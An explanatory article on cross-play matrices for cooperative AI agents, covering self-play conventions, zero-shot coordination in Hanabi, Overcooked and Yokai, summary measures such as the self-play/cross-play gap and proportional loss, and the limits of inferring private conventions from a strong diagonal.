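# Cross-play matrices: what a strong diagonal says about coordination between AI agents

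## Self-play, unfamiliar partners and conventions

A cross-play matrix shows the average scores that AI agents from several separate training runs get when they play a cooperative task in every pairing. The diagonal cells are for partners from the same run, and the rest are for partners from different runs. Often the diagonal scores are high and the rest are low. The usual explanation is that each team has settled on private conventions, which are ways of acting that work only because both partners share them. How far the matrix supports that explanation depends on how the agents learned and what counts as a convention.

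### How a team learns by self-play

The tasks are fully cooperative, meaning that every player receives the same reward. In most of them, each player sees only part of the situation and must work out the rest from what the others do. The usual mathematical model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It specifies the possible states, the actions available to each player, what each player observes in each state, how the state changes after the players act, and the shared reward.

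A policy is the rule by which an agent picks actions from what it has observed. The rule can draw on everything the agent has seen and done since the game began, and it can involve chance, in which case it assigns a probability to each possible action. A joint policy is one such rule for each player. For two players with policies π₁ and π₂, the value of the joint policy is the reward the pair can expect over a game:

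J(π₁, π₂) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the shared rewards at successive steps, E is the average over everything random (such as the shuffle of a deck), and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Self-play means choosing π₁ and π₂ together to maximize J. Often a single network controls both players, with a separate memory for each.

A training run typically starts from a neural network with random weights. The network plays against or alongside itself repeatedly, and the learning algorithm shifts the weights towards actions that earned more reward. Many parts of this process are random, including the first weights and the exploratory moves, and one number, the seed, starts all these random choices. Two runs that differ only in seed share their code, task and settings, but can still end in different joint policies. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot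 Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a learning algorithm as a map from a task to a probability distribution over joint policies, from which each run draws one. The same idea applies to policies that aren't neural networks. In the paper's experiments, a large language model writes the policy as a program, tests it in self-play and revises it for up to two hours, and a new "seed" is a fresh session with a reworded prompt.

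Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, call self-play the predominant approach to learning in such tasks. It needs no records of human play and no model of a partner, because a partner of equal strength is always available. It has also produced superhuman players in competitive games such as Go and poker.

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) explains why that record does not carry over to cooperation. A game may have many equilibria, which are combinations of strategies that no player can improve on by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the equilibria are interchangeable, so a player who has learned one half of one equilibrium loses nothing if the opponent plays half of another. In cooperative games, equilibria are not always interchangeable. Several joint policies may all reach the maximum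 of J, but half of one combined with half of another may earn no reward.

Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. Suppose run A produces the joint policy (A₁, A₂) and run B produces (B₁, B₂). In self-play, run A's return is J(A₁, A₂). Cross-play seats A₁ with B₂, and B₁ with A₂, without further training. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) defines the cross-play return as the average over the possible seatings, which for two players is the mean of J(A₁, B₂) and J(B₁, A₂). A cross-play matrix keeps the two seatings in separate cells.

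### What counts as a convention

People in the United States drive on the right and people in Japan drive on the left, and neither side is better. What matters to a driver is which side the others will use. The philosopher David Lewis built a general account on cases of this kind in *Convention* (1969). His definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reproduces in full, concerns a regularity R in how the members of a group behave in a situation that keeps coming up. R is a convention when five conditions hold and are common knowledge in the group, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on:

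1. All members follow R.
2. Each member expects the others to follow it.
3. The members have roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions.
4. Each wants everybody to follow R, so long as no more than one person fails to.
5. Some other regularity R′, which nobody could follow at the same time as R, would have won the same support had the group been following it instead.

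If R is driving on the right, R′ is driving on the left. The fifth condition is what separates conventions from other regularities. Everybody sleeps, but sleeping isn't a convention because a group could not have settled on an alternative. *Convention for One Thought* (2026), which still treats Lewis's account as arguably the received view in philosophy, gives the example of greetings. Some groups shake hands and others bow, and either works if the group settles on it. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, reduce such cases to a game in which both players receive 1 if their choices match and 0 if they do not. Both matches have the same payoff, so each player has to choose based on what they expect the other to do.

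Lewis defined convention in terms of people's expectations, preferences and knowledge about what others know, and it is far from clear that a trained network has any of these. In a 1975 objection to Lewis, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. Burge argued that their language is still conventional, because it arose by historical accident and because they could, with about as much effort, have learned a different one that did the same job. This test can be applied without knowing what anyone believes, and it fits a training run quite well if the seed takes the place of the historical accident.

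Research on cooperative AI mostly uses "convention" in a thin sense, to mean a regularity in behaviour that helps partners coordinate only because they share it, and that could just as well have been different. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, take the term from Lewis and describe such regularities as what self-play policies acquire. Bard and colleagues are more guarded, and treat an agent's conventions as a convenient abstraction, because the agents they examine learn a policy without explicitly encoding any conventions.

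"Could as well have been different" is also a matter of degree. Some philosophers, including Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman, hold that how arbitrary a solution is depends partly on how likely it was to emerge. That likelihood also affects how often two training runs match. If each run were equally likely to settle on left or right, two runs would match half the time. If nine runs in ten settled on the right, two runs would match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), even though a run that settled on the left would do just as well with its own partner.

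Agents learn both conventions and skills that help with any partner. Braking in time for an obstacle is such a skill, because it is useful whichever side of the road traffic keeps to. An agent that lacks it will do badly with unfamiliar partners even when their conventions match its own.

An agent with an adaptive policy works out its partner's habits during play, like a traveller who steps off a ferry and watches the traffic before choosing a side of the road. The policy itself need not change while it is in use. Because it takes in the history of the game, the same policy can prescribe keeping left after the partner has kept left and keeping right after the partner has kept right. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a small game that requires this kind of adaptation. Two agents must privately pick the same card out of five, but each sees the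 cards in its own random order and colours, so fixed rules such as "take the leftmost" or "take the blue one" are useless. The agents may point at cards before choosing, and they must use the pointing to agree on one.

A convention also doesn't have to be private to the pair that trained together. Many experienced players of the card game Hanabi follow a published system, the H-Group conventions, and can play with a stranger who has read it too. Chirra and colleagues complain that the standard formulation of the problem of unfamiliar partners omits this ordinary case, in which people agree on conventions beforehand without practising together.

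### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

That standard way of posing the problem comes from Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Several designers build agents for cooperative tasks. They may agree in advance on a general training method but not on a particular strategy, and their agents don't observe one another before they play. The paper's example is self-driving cars from different firms that meet in novel traffic situations. Zero-shot coordination means cooperating well under these conditions, from the first game with an unfamiliar partner.

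People in such a position can often rely on what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points. Two friends who lose each other in New York and can't communicate will each try to think of the place that stands out. Hu and colleagues assume that their agents share the rules of the task but no names or associations that would make one of several equivalent options stand out, which makes it hard to coordinate on, say, one of ten identical levers. This assumption suits networks that start from random weights better than programs written by language models. As Chirra and colleagues acknowledge, knowledge that the models share from their earlier training may help independently written policies to agree.

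Ad hoc teamwork is an older, closely related problem in which, for example, a robot joins an existing football team and has to fit in. Typically the newcomer is supposed to learn how its teammates play and what they can do while playing with them. In the pure zero-shot setting of Hu and colleagues, the agent can't do this, because training has fixed its policy and it has no recordings of its partner from which to build a model. But its task is easier in one respect, because its partner's designer was also preparing for strangers, whereas the robot may join a team that has spent years perfecting its own habits.

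In practice the border is less sharp than this suggests. Gessler and colleagues have built zero-shot tasks that no fixed set of signals can solve with an unknown partner, so the two agents have to settle on signals as they play. They still can't practice together before the first game, but they can learn from each other during it.

### Hanabi, Overcooked and Yokai

Most of the evidence on cross-play comes from simulated versions of three games.

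In Hanabi, two to five players try to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, each running from 1 to 5. They hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees every hand except their own. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand and uses one of the team's eight information tokens; discarding recovers a token. If a played card comes next on its stack, it stays there and earns a point. Otherwise, the team loses one of its three lives. The maximum score is 25. Under the published rules, which the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) also applies, a team that loses all three lives scores 0. Much early research let such a team keep its points, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

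Bard and colleagues calculate that a game allows at most 29 hints, too few to reveal both the colour and rank of all 25 cards that the team needs to play. Good teams therefore use hints to convey more than their literal content. If a teammate uses a hint to point out a single red card, the player holding it may reasonably conclude that the card is ready to play, even without knowing its rank.

In Overcooked, a research version of a popular video game, players control cooks in a small grid kitchen. They carry ingredients to a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it, and every delivery rewards all players equally. The five kitchen layouts in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) are Cramped Room, Coordination Ring, Counter Circuit, Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination. Every player sees the whole kitchen, so the cooks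 may not need to communicate, but they still have to divide the work and stay out of each other's way.

Gessler and colleagues changed that in the second version, OvercookedV2. Each cook now sees only a limited distance. There are several ingredients, and the game draws a recipe at random at the start of each episode. Only a cook near an indicator block can read it. In some layouts, a cook can press a button that shows the recipe to the other for a while, but pressing it reduces the reward. In layouts without a button, the cooks must rely on the game's signal that a delivery was correct, or on what they can infer from the ingredients a partner puts in the pot. A layout can also penalize delivering the wrong dish, so scores can fall below zero.

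Yokai starts with a square of face-down cards, 16 in four colours in the original game and nine in three colours in a smaller version that Ruhdorfer and colleagues use. The players have to gather each colour into one connected group. On each turn, a player looks privately at two cards, moves one card, and then either turns up a hint card or places a face-up hint card on a card in the square. A hint may show several colours, and it may be false. The other players see which cards were looked at, but not their colours. Instead of taking a turn, a player may declare the game over. If the colours are correctly grouped, the team scores 5 points for each hint card still face down and 2 for each one turned up but not placed. Each placed hint adds a point if it is right and subtracts one if it is wrong. Most of the possible score comes from stopping early, before anybody has seen every card, but a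 player who stops too soon loses the game for the team.

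## How a cross-play matrix is built and summarised

### From training runs to a table

The first step is to choose the agents. In the simplest design, researchers run one training method S times, changing only the seed. Gessler and colleagues did this with ten seeds for each method and kitchen layout. Hu and colleagues also varied the network, using four architectures with three seeds each to get twelve Hanabi agents per training method. The chosen agents aren't always a fair sample of what a method produces. For their two-player Hanabi table, Bard and colleagues kept the ten best of 50 runs of one algorithm and added an agent from another algorithm. Roughly a third of the 50 runs stalled below 15 points, and none of these are in the table.

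Training then stops for good. Write run i's policies for the first and second seats as π₁ⁱ and π₂ⁱ. The researchers pair every first-seat policy with every second-seat policy, including the one it learned with, and each pair plays many games. The entry in row i and column j is the average score over those games, which is an estimate of

M(i, j) = J(π₁ⁱ, π₂ʲ)

S runs give S² entries, with S on the diagonal and S(S − 1) off it. Ten agents give 10 self-play entries and 90 cross-play entries. Gessler and colleagues played 500 games per pair, Bard and colleagues 1,000, and Hu and colleagues 10,000, so one 12 × 12 matrix took 1.44 million games of Hanabi. Playing more games makes each entry more precise but doesn't increase the number of agents.

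A small game from Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, is simple enough to fill in a matrix by hand. It has 16 rounds. In each round the first player, Alice, sees a random number from 1 to 4 and takes one of four actions, A to D. The second player, Bob, sees the action and guesses the number. A correct guess earns 1 point and a wrong one costs 1. (Either player can also bail out of a round for 0 points, and Bob learns the true number after each round. Assume that the agents below ignore both possibilities.) Suppose three training runs, X, Y and Z, end in these codes:

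| Run | Action for 1 | Action for 2 | Action for 3 | Action for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | B | C | D |
| Y | A | C | B | D |
| Z | B | A | D | C |

The codes of X and Y are examples from the paper, and Z is an addition. Any Alice and Bob from the same run win every round and score 16. If X's Alice plays with Y's Bob, he understands her for 1 and 4 but confuses 2 with 3, so on average they win half the rounds and lose half. Z's code agrees with the others nowhere, so Z's agents lose every round with X's or Y's. The expected scores are:

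| | Bob from X | Bob from Y | Bob from Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice from X | 16 | 0 | −16 |
| Alice from Y | 0 | 16 | −16 |
| Alice from Z | −16 | −16 | 16 |

The zeros come from codes that half agree. An intermediate entry in a real matrix may also come from partial agreement, or it may be the average of some very good games and some very bad ones.

If a trained policy involves chance, researchers can leave it that way or make it always take the most probable action, and this choice can change the matrix entries. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) calls the second option greedification.

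Researchers also have to decide what to score. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) compares self-driving agents by success rate and by how realistic their driving is. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues let a team that loses its third life keep its points, while Bard and colleagues give it 0. Bard and colleagues expected this choice to matter little in self-play, where partners run no risk of misreading each other, but their experiments suggested that it matters a good deal for agents that haven't trained together. The stricter rule therefore mostly lowers the off-diagonal entries, which can make the diagonal stronger for the same agents.

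### Averages, seats and larger teams

Two averages summarise the matrix:

Self-play score = (1/S) × the sum of M(i, i) over all i

Cross-play score = (1/(S(S − 1))) × the sum of M(i, j) over all i ≠ j

The gap is the self-play score minus the cross-play score. The proportional loss is the gap divided by the self-play score.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, average over the two seatings before they average over pairs:

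XP(i, j) = ½ [M(i, j) + M(j, i)]

Averaging a pair's two cells doesn't change the cross-play score, because the sum over i ≠ j already includes both. But it hides differences between the seats. Suppose only the first cook in a kitchen can see the recipe. A's first cook and B's second cook score 18 together, but B's first cook and A's second cook score 2. After averaging, both cells are 10, so the matrix no longer shows that one of the two seatings works well.

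When the two seats are alike, it matters little which agent takes which seat. Bard and colleagues drew the starting player at random for each game, so M(i, j) and M(j, i) estimate the same number in their two-player table. Because tasks differ in how alike the seats are, the coding agents in Chirra and colleagues' study wrote separate policies for the two cooks in OvercookedV2 but a single policy for both players in Hanabi and Yokai.

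With more than two players, "cross-play" can mean several things. Forkel and colleagues take n joint policies for a game with n players, seat one policy from each, and average over every way of assigning the runs to the seats:

XP(π¹, …, πⁿ) = the mean of J(π₁^φ(1), …, πₙ^φ(n)) over all permutations φ of 1, …, n

Here φ(k) is the run that supplies the policy for seat k. Runs A, B and C can be assigned to the three seats in six ways, including (A₁, B₂, C₃) and (B₁, A₂, C₃). In each assignment, no two of the policies have trained together.

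In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) keep every combination instead. With d runs and n seats, the table becomes an n-dimensional array with d entries for complete teams and dⁿ − d for mixed ones. Five runs of a four-player game give 625 entries, 620 of them mixed. In only 120 of those 620 do all four players come from different runs (5 × 4 × 3 × 2). In the other 500, at least two players trained together, so the off-diagonal average can be quite different from Forkel and colleagues' measure. For large n, Lanctot and colleagues suggest estimating the average from a sample of the entries.

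Bard and colleagues kept the matrix for four-player Hanabi two-dimensional by seating one copy of agent i with three copies of agent j. M(i, j) is the score when i joins j's team, and M(j, i) is the score when j joins i's, so the two need not be equal. A single newcomer among the four players lowered scores dramatically.

### Five patterns

The matrices in the next table are invented. Each column holds one matrix for four agents, with scores from 0 to 100. The row for A gives the scores of A's first-seat policy when paired with the second-seat policies of A, B, C and D, in that order. The other rows work the same way.

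| | Strong diagonal | Even matrix | Blocks | Weak row and column | Low everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 10 13 11 | 90 89 91 88 | 90 88 10 10 | 90 90 13 89 | 11 10 12 10 |
| B | 14 92 10 13 | 91 92 90 89 | 89 92 11 13 | 91 92 11 90 | 10 13 11 12 |
| C | 11 14 91 12 | 88 91 91 90 | 10 14 91 90 | 12 15 19 10 | 12 10 12 11 |
| D | 13 10 13 91 | 90 92 91 91 | 12 11 86 91 | 90 90 11 91 | 11 12 11 12 |
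| Self-play score | 91 | 91 | 91 | 73 | 12 |
| Cross-play score | 12 | 90 | 37 | 51 | 11 |
| Gap | 79 | 1 | 54 | 22 | 1 |
| Proportional loss | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

A strong diagonal may mean that each team has learned something the others don't share. Hu and colleagues found a very clear case with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a learning algorithm for Hanabi. Twelve SAD agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their own partners and 2.52 with one another's. Most examples are less clear. On the Overcooked layout Counter Circuit, Gessler and colleagues' self-play agents scored 163 on the diagonal and averaged 59 off it, but the off-diagonal pairs varied widely. Some did as well as partners who had trained together, many did badly and a few failed completely.

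In an **even matrix**, it seems to make no difference which run a partner came from. In Cramped Room, the simplest Overcooked kitchen, the two scores were 259 and 257. The driving agents in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* gave a set of 5 × 5 matrices for each saved stage of training, with no systematic drop away from the diagonal. Chirra and colleagues report that programs the language model Claude Fable 5.1 wrote for the nine-card version of Yokai with perfect memory scored 7.0 in both self-play and cross-play.

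Square blocks of high scores along the diagonal suggest groups of agents that are compatible with each other but not with the rest. The cross-play score is least informative for this pattern. In the invented example it is 37, although every pair of different agents scores either at least 86 or at most 14. The blocks are visible only if compatible agents are next to each other in the table. Listing the same four agents as A, C, B, D would break the blocks into a chequerboard without changing any of the four summary numbers.

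For this reason some researchers have an algorithm look for the groups. Ni and colleagues first compute a similarity for each pair of teams:

s(A, B) = [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)] / [J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂)]

In the block example, A and B have a similarity of 177/182, or 0.97, while A and C have a similarity of 20/181, or 0.11. A clustering method then determines the number of groups and sorts the teams into them. *ConventionPlay* (2026) treats each cluster of similar rows as a convention.

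A real example of a block appears in Hu and colleagues' results for SAD combined with Other-Play, their method for discouraging arbitrary choices during training. The three agents with the simplest network cooperated almost perfectly with each other, and scores fell as the networks became more complicated.

If an agent's row and column are both weak, meaning it does badly with every partner, the trouble probably lies with that agent. It has an outsized effect on the cross-play average, since one agent among twelve accounts for 22 of the 132 off-diagonal cells. When Hu and colleagues removed the worst agent from the matrix for SAD with Other-Play, the cross-play score rose from 15.32 to 18.28. Those two averages imply that the removed agent scored about half a point per game with the other eleven.

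The diagonal cell helps distinguish an agent that plays badly with everyone from one that fails only with strangers. In the invented matrix, C scores 19 even with its own partner, so it may simply be a weak player. Hu and colleagues' outlier was different. The twelve agents averaged 23.93 in self-play, so the outlier must have averaged at least 12 with its own partner, even if the other eleven always scored a perfect 25.

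An agent can also be weaker than the others in the matrix and still play well with them. The Hanabi matrix in the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* includes a policy that imitates human players and scored 19.53 in self-play. It generally scored higher with the stronger agents in the table, so its diagonal cell was lower than most of the other cells in its column.

When scores are **low everywhere**, the agents may not have learned the task, in which case the matrix shows little about their conventions. Gessler and colleagues tested Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent to play with a population of self-play agents and their earlier versions. On one OvercookedV2 layout, it scored 22 in self-play and 1 in cross-play. In a nine-card version of Yokai with imperfect memory, Other-Play scored 0.0 on both measures. The gap between self-play and cross-play scores can't by itself distinguish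 a matrix with low scores everywhere from one with evenly high scores. In the invented examples, the gap is 1 in both cases.

### Two meanings of diagonal dominance

Applied to a cross-play matrix, "diagonal dominance" means that the diagonal entries are clearly higher than the other entries in their rows and columns. Linear algebra has a stricter condition with the same name. A matrix is diagonally dominant in that sense if, in every row, the size of the diagonal entry is at least the sum of the sizes of all the others:

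|M(i, i)| ≥ the sum of |M(i, j)| over all j ≠ i

Strict diagonal dominance, which uses > in place of ≥, guarantees that the matrix has an inverse. This is useful for solving systems of equations but has no obvious bearing on coordination between agents.

Take four agents that score 20 with their own partners and 10 with everyone else's:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
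| B | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The gap is 10 and the proportional loss is 0.5, so agents lose half their score when they switch partners. The diagonal dominates in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't meet the algebraic condition because the other entries in each row add up to 30, which is more than the diagonal entry of 20.

Whether a matrix meets the condition also depends on the number of agents. With S agents and the same scores, the condition requires 20 ≥ 10(S − 1). Two agents satisfy it easily, three satisfy it with an exact tie, and adding a fourth breaks it even though the first three play exactly as before. Even the SAD matrix fails. Its off-diagonal entries average 2.52, so the eleven in each row add up to 27.7 on average. This is more than the average diagonal entry of 23.97, so at least one row must break the condition. With ten agents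 and the same averages, a typical row would pass.

Because the condition uses absolute values, it also treats a score of −10 with a stranger exactly like a score of +10.

### Joint-policy correlation

Lanctot and colleagues gave an early description of the whole procedure. They wanted to measure how much agents overfit to the ones they learn alongside in independent reinforcement learning, where each agent treats the others as part of its environment. They repeated each experiment with different seeds, then played 100 episodes for every combination of a first and a second player. They called the result a joint-policy correlation matrix and summarised it with the proportional loss.

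The main test was a game called Laser Tag. Two agents move around a grid, and each sees 17 squares ahead, ten to either side and two behind. They can fire beams of light. When an agent has been hit twice, it jumps back to a starting point and the agent that tagged it gets 1 point. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. In Gathering, a variant without tagging, the agents collect apples that grow back at a fixed rate, for 1 point each. Independent learners got these results:

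| Game | Mean of diagonal | Mean of other entries | Proportional loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser Tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 0.342 |
| Laser Tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 0.717 |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.003 |

Switching to a partner from an otherwise identical run reduced the reward by about a third on the smallest map, where the agents can see almost everything, and by more than two thirds on the largest, where they see a smaller part of the map. Lanctot and colleagues presume that Gathering shows almost no loss because the agents don't need to coordinate to pick apples.

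They then trained each policy against a mixture of other policies, a method they call deep cognitive hierarchies. On the largest Laser Tag map, the diagonal mean fell slightly, from 20.15 to 18.72, while the mean of the other entries rose from 5.71 to 15.90. That cut the loss to 0.150. In another game, Pathfind, agents trained this way scored slightly higher with strangers (91.49) than with their own partners (90.15), so the loss was just below zero.

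Each entry in the Laser Tag matrix is the sum of the two players' rewards, which in this game is the number of tags they made between them. The entries don't measure cooperation, because every tag is a success for one agent and a setback for the other. A score of 30 could come from two agents that keep tagging each other, or from one that tags a helpless opponent 30 times. The low off-diagonal scores show that the agents' results depended heavily on whom they had learned with. It is less clear whether this is a failure to coordinate, since the agents had no common goal.

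Lanctot and colleagues recommend a separate array and a separate loss for each player in games where the players' rewards or roles differ. One player may suffer much more than another from a change of partner, and a single sum can hide that. This problem doesn't arise in the fully cooperative tasks that most later work uses.

### Where the proportional loss breaks down

Lanctot and colleagues introduced their formula for games with non-negative rewards. OvercookedV2 doesn't meet that condition, because some layouts penalise wrong deliveries. On the layout Grounded Coordination Simple, plain self-play agents scored 154 with their own partners and −55 with others. The proportional loss is (154 + 55)/154, so the agents appear to lose about 136% of their reward.

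Only one of the two cooks on this layout can see the recipe. Gessler and colleagues watched recorded games and found that agents had learned to signal to each other, for example by placing an ingredient on the middle counter. The signals failed with an unfamiliar partner, and some pairs stopped working altogether while others kept delivering the wrong dish. Two cooks who stood still all game would score 0, a loss of 1, so a loss above 1 means that the average pair of unfamiliar partners did worse than if they had done nothing. The cross-play scores varied greatly around their average, though, with a standard deviation of 124.

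In other tasks, a score of zero may have no particular meaning, and then the loss depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point. The three codes in the game of Alice and Bob give a self-play score of 16 and a cross-play score of −10.7, so the gap is 26.7 and the loss is 1.67. If the rules awarded one extra point per round whatever the players did, no agent would have a reason to behave differently. The scores would become 32 and 5.3, and the gap would still be 26.7, but the loss would drop to 0.83.

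The loss can also mislead when the self-play score is close to zero, because the formula divides by that score. On the OvercookedV2 layout Demo Cook Simple, plain self-play scored 172 with its own partners and 36 with others, a loss of 0.79. Fictitious Co-Play scored 22 and 1, a loss of 0.95, so it ranks as worse even though it had hardly any reward to lose. On Yokai, Other-Play scored 0.0 and 0.0, so its loss is 0/0, which is undefined. A negative self-play score flips the sign of the loss, so agents that do even worse with strangers appear to have improved.

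The gap avoids these problems, but it is in the units of the game. It was 21.45 points for SAD in Hanabi and 104 for self-play in Overcooked's Counter Circuit layout, which makes the Overcooked agents look far more dependent on their partners. The proportional losses, 0.89 for SAD and 0.64 for self-play, make the SAD agents look more dependent. Readers can calculate either measure from the self-play and cross-play scores, but they can't recover those scores from the gap or the loss alone.

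## The argument from a strong diagonal to private conventions

Chirra and colleagues and *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* both give the usual explanation of a strong diagonal, that self-play leaves each team with arbitrary conventions of its own. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The diagonal scores are high, so each team is competent.
2. The agents had the same task and the same training method, and their training differed only in chance events.
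3. So the low off-diagonal scores come from the pairing and not from either agent alone.
4. The task has several equally good but mutually incompatible solutions, and chance picks among them.
5. So part of what each team learned is a convention that does not transfer to other teams.

The matrix supplies the scores for premises 1 and 3. Evidence for premise 2 has to come from the researchers' description of the training. Premise 4 is about the task and what training does in it, so a table of scores can't settle it. If premise 4 is true, we should expect a strong diagonal, but other causes can produce one too.

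### What each premise needs

Premise 1 needs a standard for what counts as high. A Hanabi team that averages 24 out of 25 clearly plays well. A kitchen task may have no known maximum score, and its diagonal can be far above the rest of the matrix even when every team plays badly. The premise is also about teams, but the argument draws a conclusion about single agents. Suppose the first cook in run A learned to make all the soup while the second stood aside, and in run B the second cook did all the work. Both teams score well. But if B's first cook plays with A's second cook, they deliver nothing, because neither learned to cook.

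Premise 2 holds if the runs differ only in seed. If they also differ in network size, settings or length of training, any of these differences might make two agents incompatible, even if neither agent made an arbitrary choice between equally good options. The premise also fails if an agent's training depended on the other agents in the matrix. Some methods train agents to score badly with one another to produce a varied population. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* describes how such agents can get low cross-play scores by sabotaging the game.

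A short calculation supports premise 3. Suppose each agent contributed a fixed amount to the score, whoever its partner was:

M(i, j) = aᵢ + bⱼ

The self-play score would then be the mean of the a's plus the mean of the b's. The cross-play score would be the same, because each aᵢ and each bⱼ appears S − 1 times off the diagonal. The gap would be zero however much the agents differed in quality, so a gap means that the score depends partly on which agents are paired.

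Weak agents can still create a gap between self-play and cross-play scores if a team is only as good as its weaker member. For example, if two agents are good and two are weak, and a team scores 1 when both members are good and 0 otherwise, the self-play score is 0.5. Only 2 of the 12 off-diagonal cells contain a 1, so the cross-play score is 0.17. Premise 1 rules this out if it means that every diagonal entry is high, not just the average. It doesn't rule out agents that play well only in familiar situations and play badly with any unfamiliar partner, even one with the same conventions. If the agents are like that, premise 3 is false or at least misleading.

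A theorem in *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* (2023) shows what does follow from a large drop. Take an agent π and two possible teammates, σ and σ′. The teammates are ε-similar if, for every possible course of the game, the probability of that course with σ′ is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times its probability with σ. If returns lie between 0 and 1, then

(1 − ε) J(π, σ) ≤ J(π, σ′) ≤ (1 + ε) J(π, σ)

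An agent that scores 24 with its own partner and 2.4 with another gets 90% less return with the second, so the two partners can't be ε-similar for any ε below 0.9 and must behave quite differently in games with this agent. But the theorem applies equally whether the second partner has other conventions or plays badly.

Premise 4 holds only if the task has more than one solution, the solutions are about equally good, half of one solution fails when paired with half of another, and chance decides which one a run learns. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) argues that a self-play algorithm will in general learn one of the optimal joint policies at random. In its example, two robots on a collision course can swerve left, swerve right or slow down. Robots trained by self-play would learn to swerve left or right at random,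 and would crash half the time when they met robots from other runs.

*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) tests the premise on a tiny version of Hanabi. Chance deals one of two hands, and players 2 and 3 can use one of two signals to decide whether to take action a or action b. Either signal can come to mean a. In 30 self-play runs that differed only in their random starting point, the signals did not always acquire the same meaning, so a player could misread partners from another run.

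In full Hanabi, nobody can list all the good solutions, but symmetry proves that many of them come in families. Renaming the colours leaves the rules and the scoring as they were. If φ is such a renaming and both partners apply it, their expected score doesn't change:

J(φ(π₁), φ(π₂)) = J(π₁, π₂)

Suppose a team uses the five hint colours to point to the five positions in a partner's hand, with red for the first card, yellow for the second and so on. There are 5! = 120 ways to match colours with positions, all equally good. Two runs that each picked a code at random would, on average, agree on the position for one of the five colours.

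This proof covers only arbitrary choices about colour. If every colour of hint means the same thing to a team, swapping the colours leaves its policy unchanged, so the swap doesn't produce a second solution. The proof also doesn't show that reading a hint as "play your newest card" is as good as reading it as "play your oldest", because the newest and oldest cards differ in ways that matter in the game. Only experiment can show whether the two readings are equally good.

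Premise 4 would be false if the task had one best solution and the runs had got stuck at different points short of it. Each team would still have habits that the others lacked, but these wouldn't be conventions in the sense used here, because a different habit would have worked better. The premise would also be false if something other than chance determined which convention each team adopted, as happens when researchers train agents to be incompatible. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) warns that agents trained this way may score high in self-play and low in cross-play even though their conventions have much the same meaning.

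Even if all the premises hold, it follows only that part of what a team learned is conventional. The drop in score from self-play to cross-play is a poor guide to how large that part is. Under the published rules of Hanabi, for example, a team that misreads three hints and plays the wrong card each time scores 0, even if the partners agree on everything else.

### Ten equal levers

Hu and colleagues use a game in which the premises are easy to check. Two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers. Both receive 1 if they pull the same lever and 0 otherwise.

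A self-play run ends with both partners pulling the same lever. Call the lever that run i learns Kᵢ. The entries of the matrix are then

M(i, i) = 1

M(i, j) = 1 if Kᵢ = Kⱼ, and 0 otherwise

Every diagonal entry is 1. If each run is equally likely to settle on any lever, two runs both choose lever 1 with probability 1/10 × 1/10, and the same goes for the other nine levers. The expected off-diagonal entry is therefore

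10 × (1/10 × 1/10) = 0.1

The gap is 0.9, and so is the proportional loss. No pair of agents scores 0.1, though, because each pair either always matches or never does. A matrix of ten runs has 90 off-diagonal cells, and on average nine of them contain a 1. The chance that all ten runs pick different levers, which would make every off-diagonal cell 0, is 10!/10¹⁰, or about 1 in 2,800. So the typical matrix has a few small blocks of compatible agents, even though the agents in this game don't differ in skill.

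The 0.1 also depends on all levers being equally likely. Suppose half of all runs learned lever 1, perhaps because of how the network starts out, and the rest were spread evenly over the other nine. The expected off-diagonal entry would then be 0.5² + 9 × (1/18)², or about 0.28, even though the levers would be just as interchangeable as before. So a cross-play score can't be turned into a count of the available conventions.

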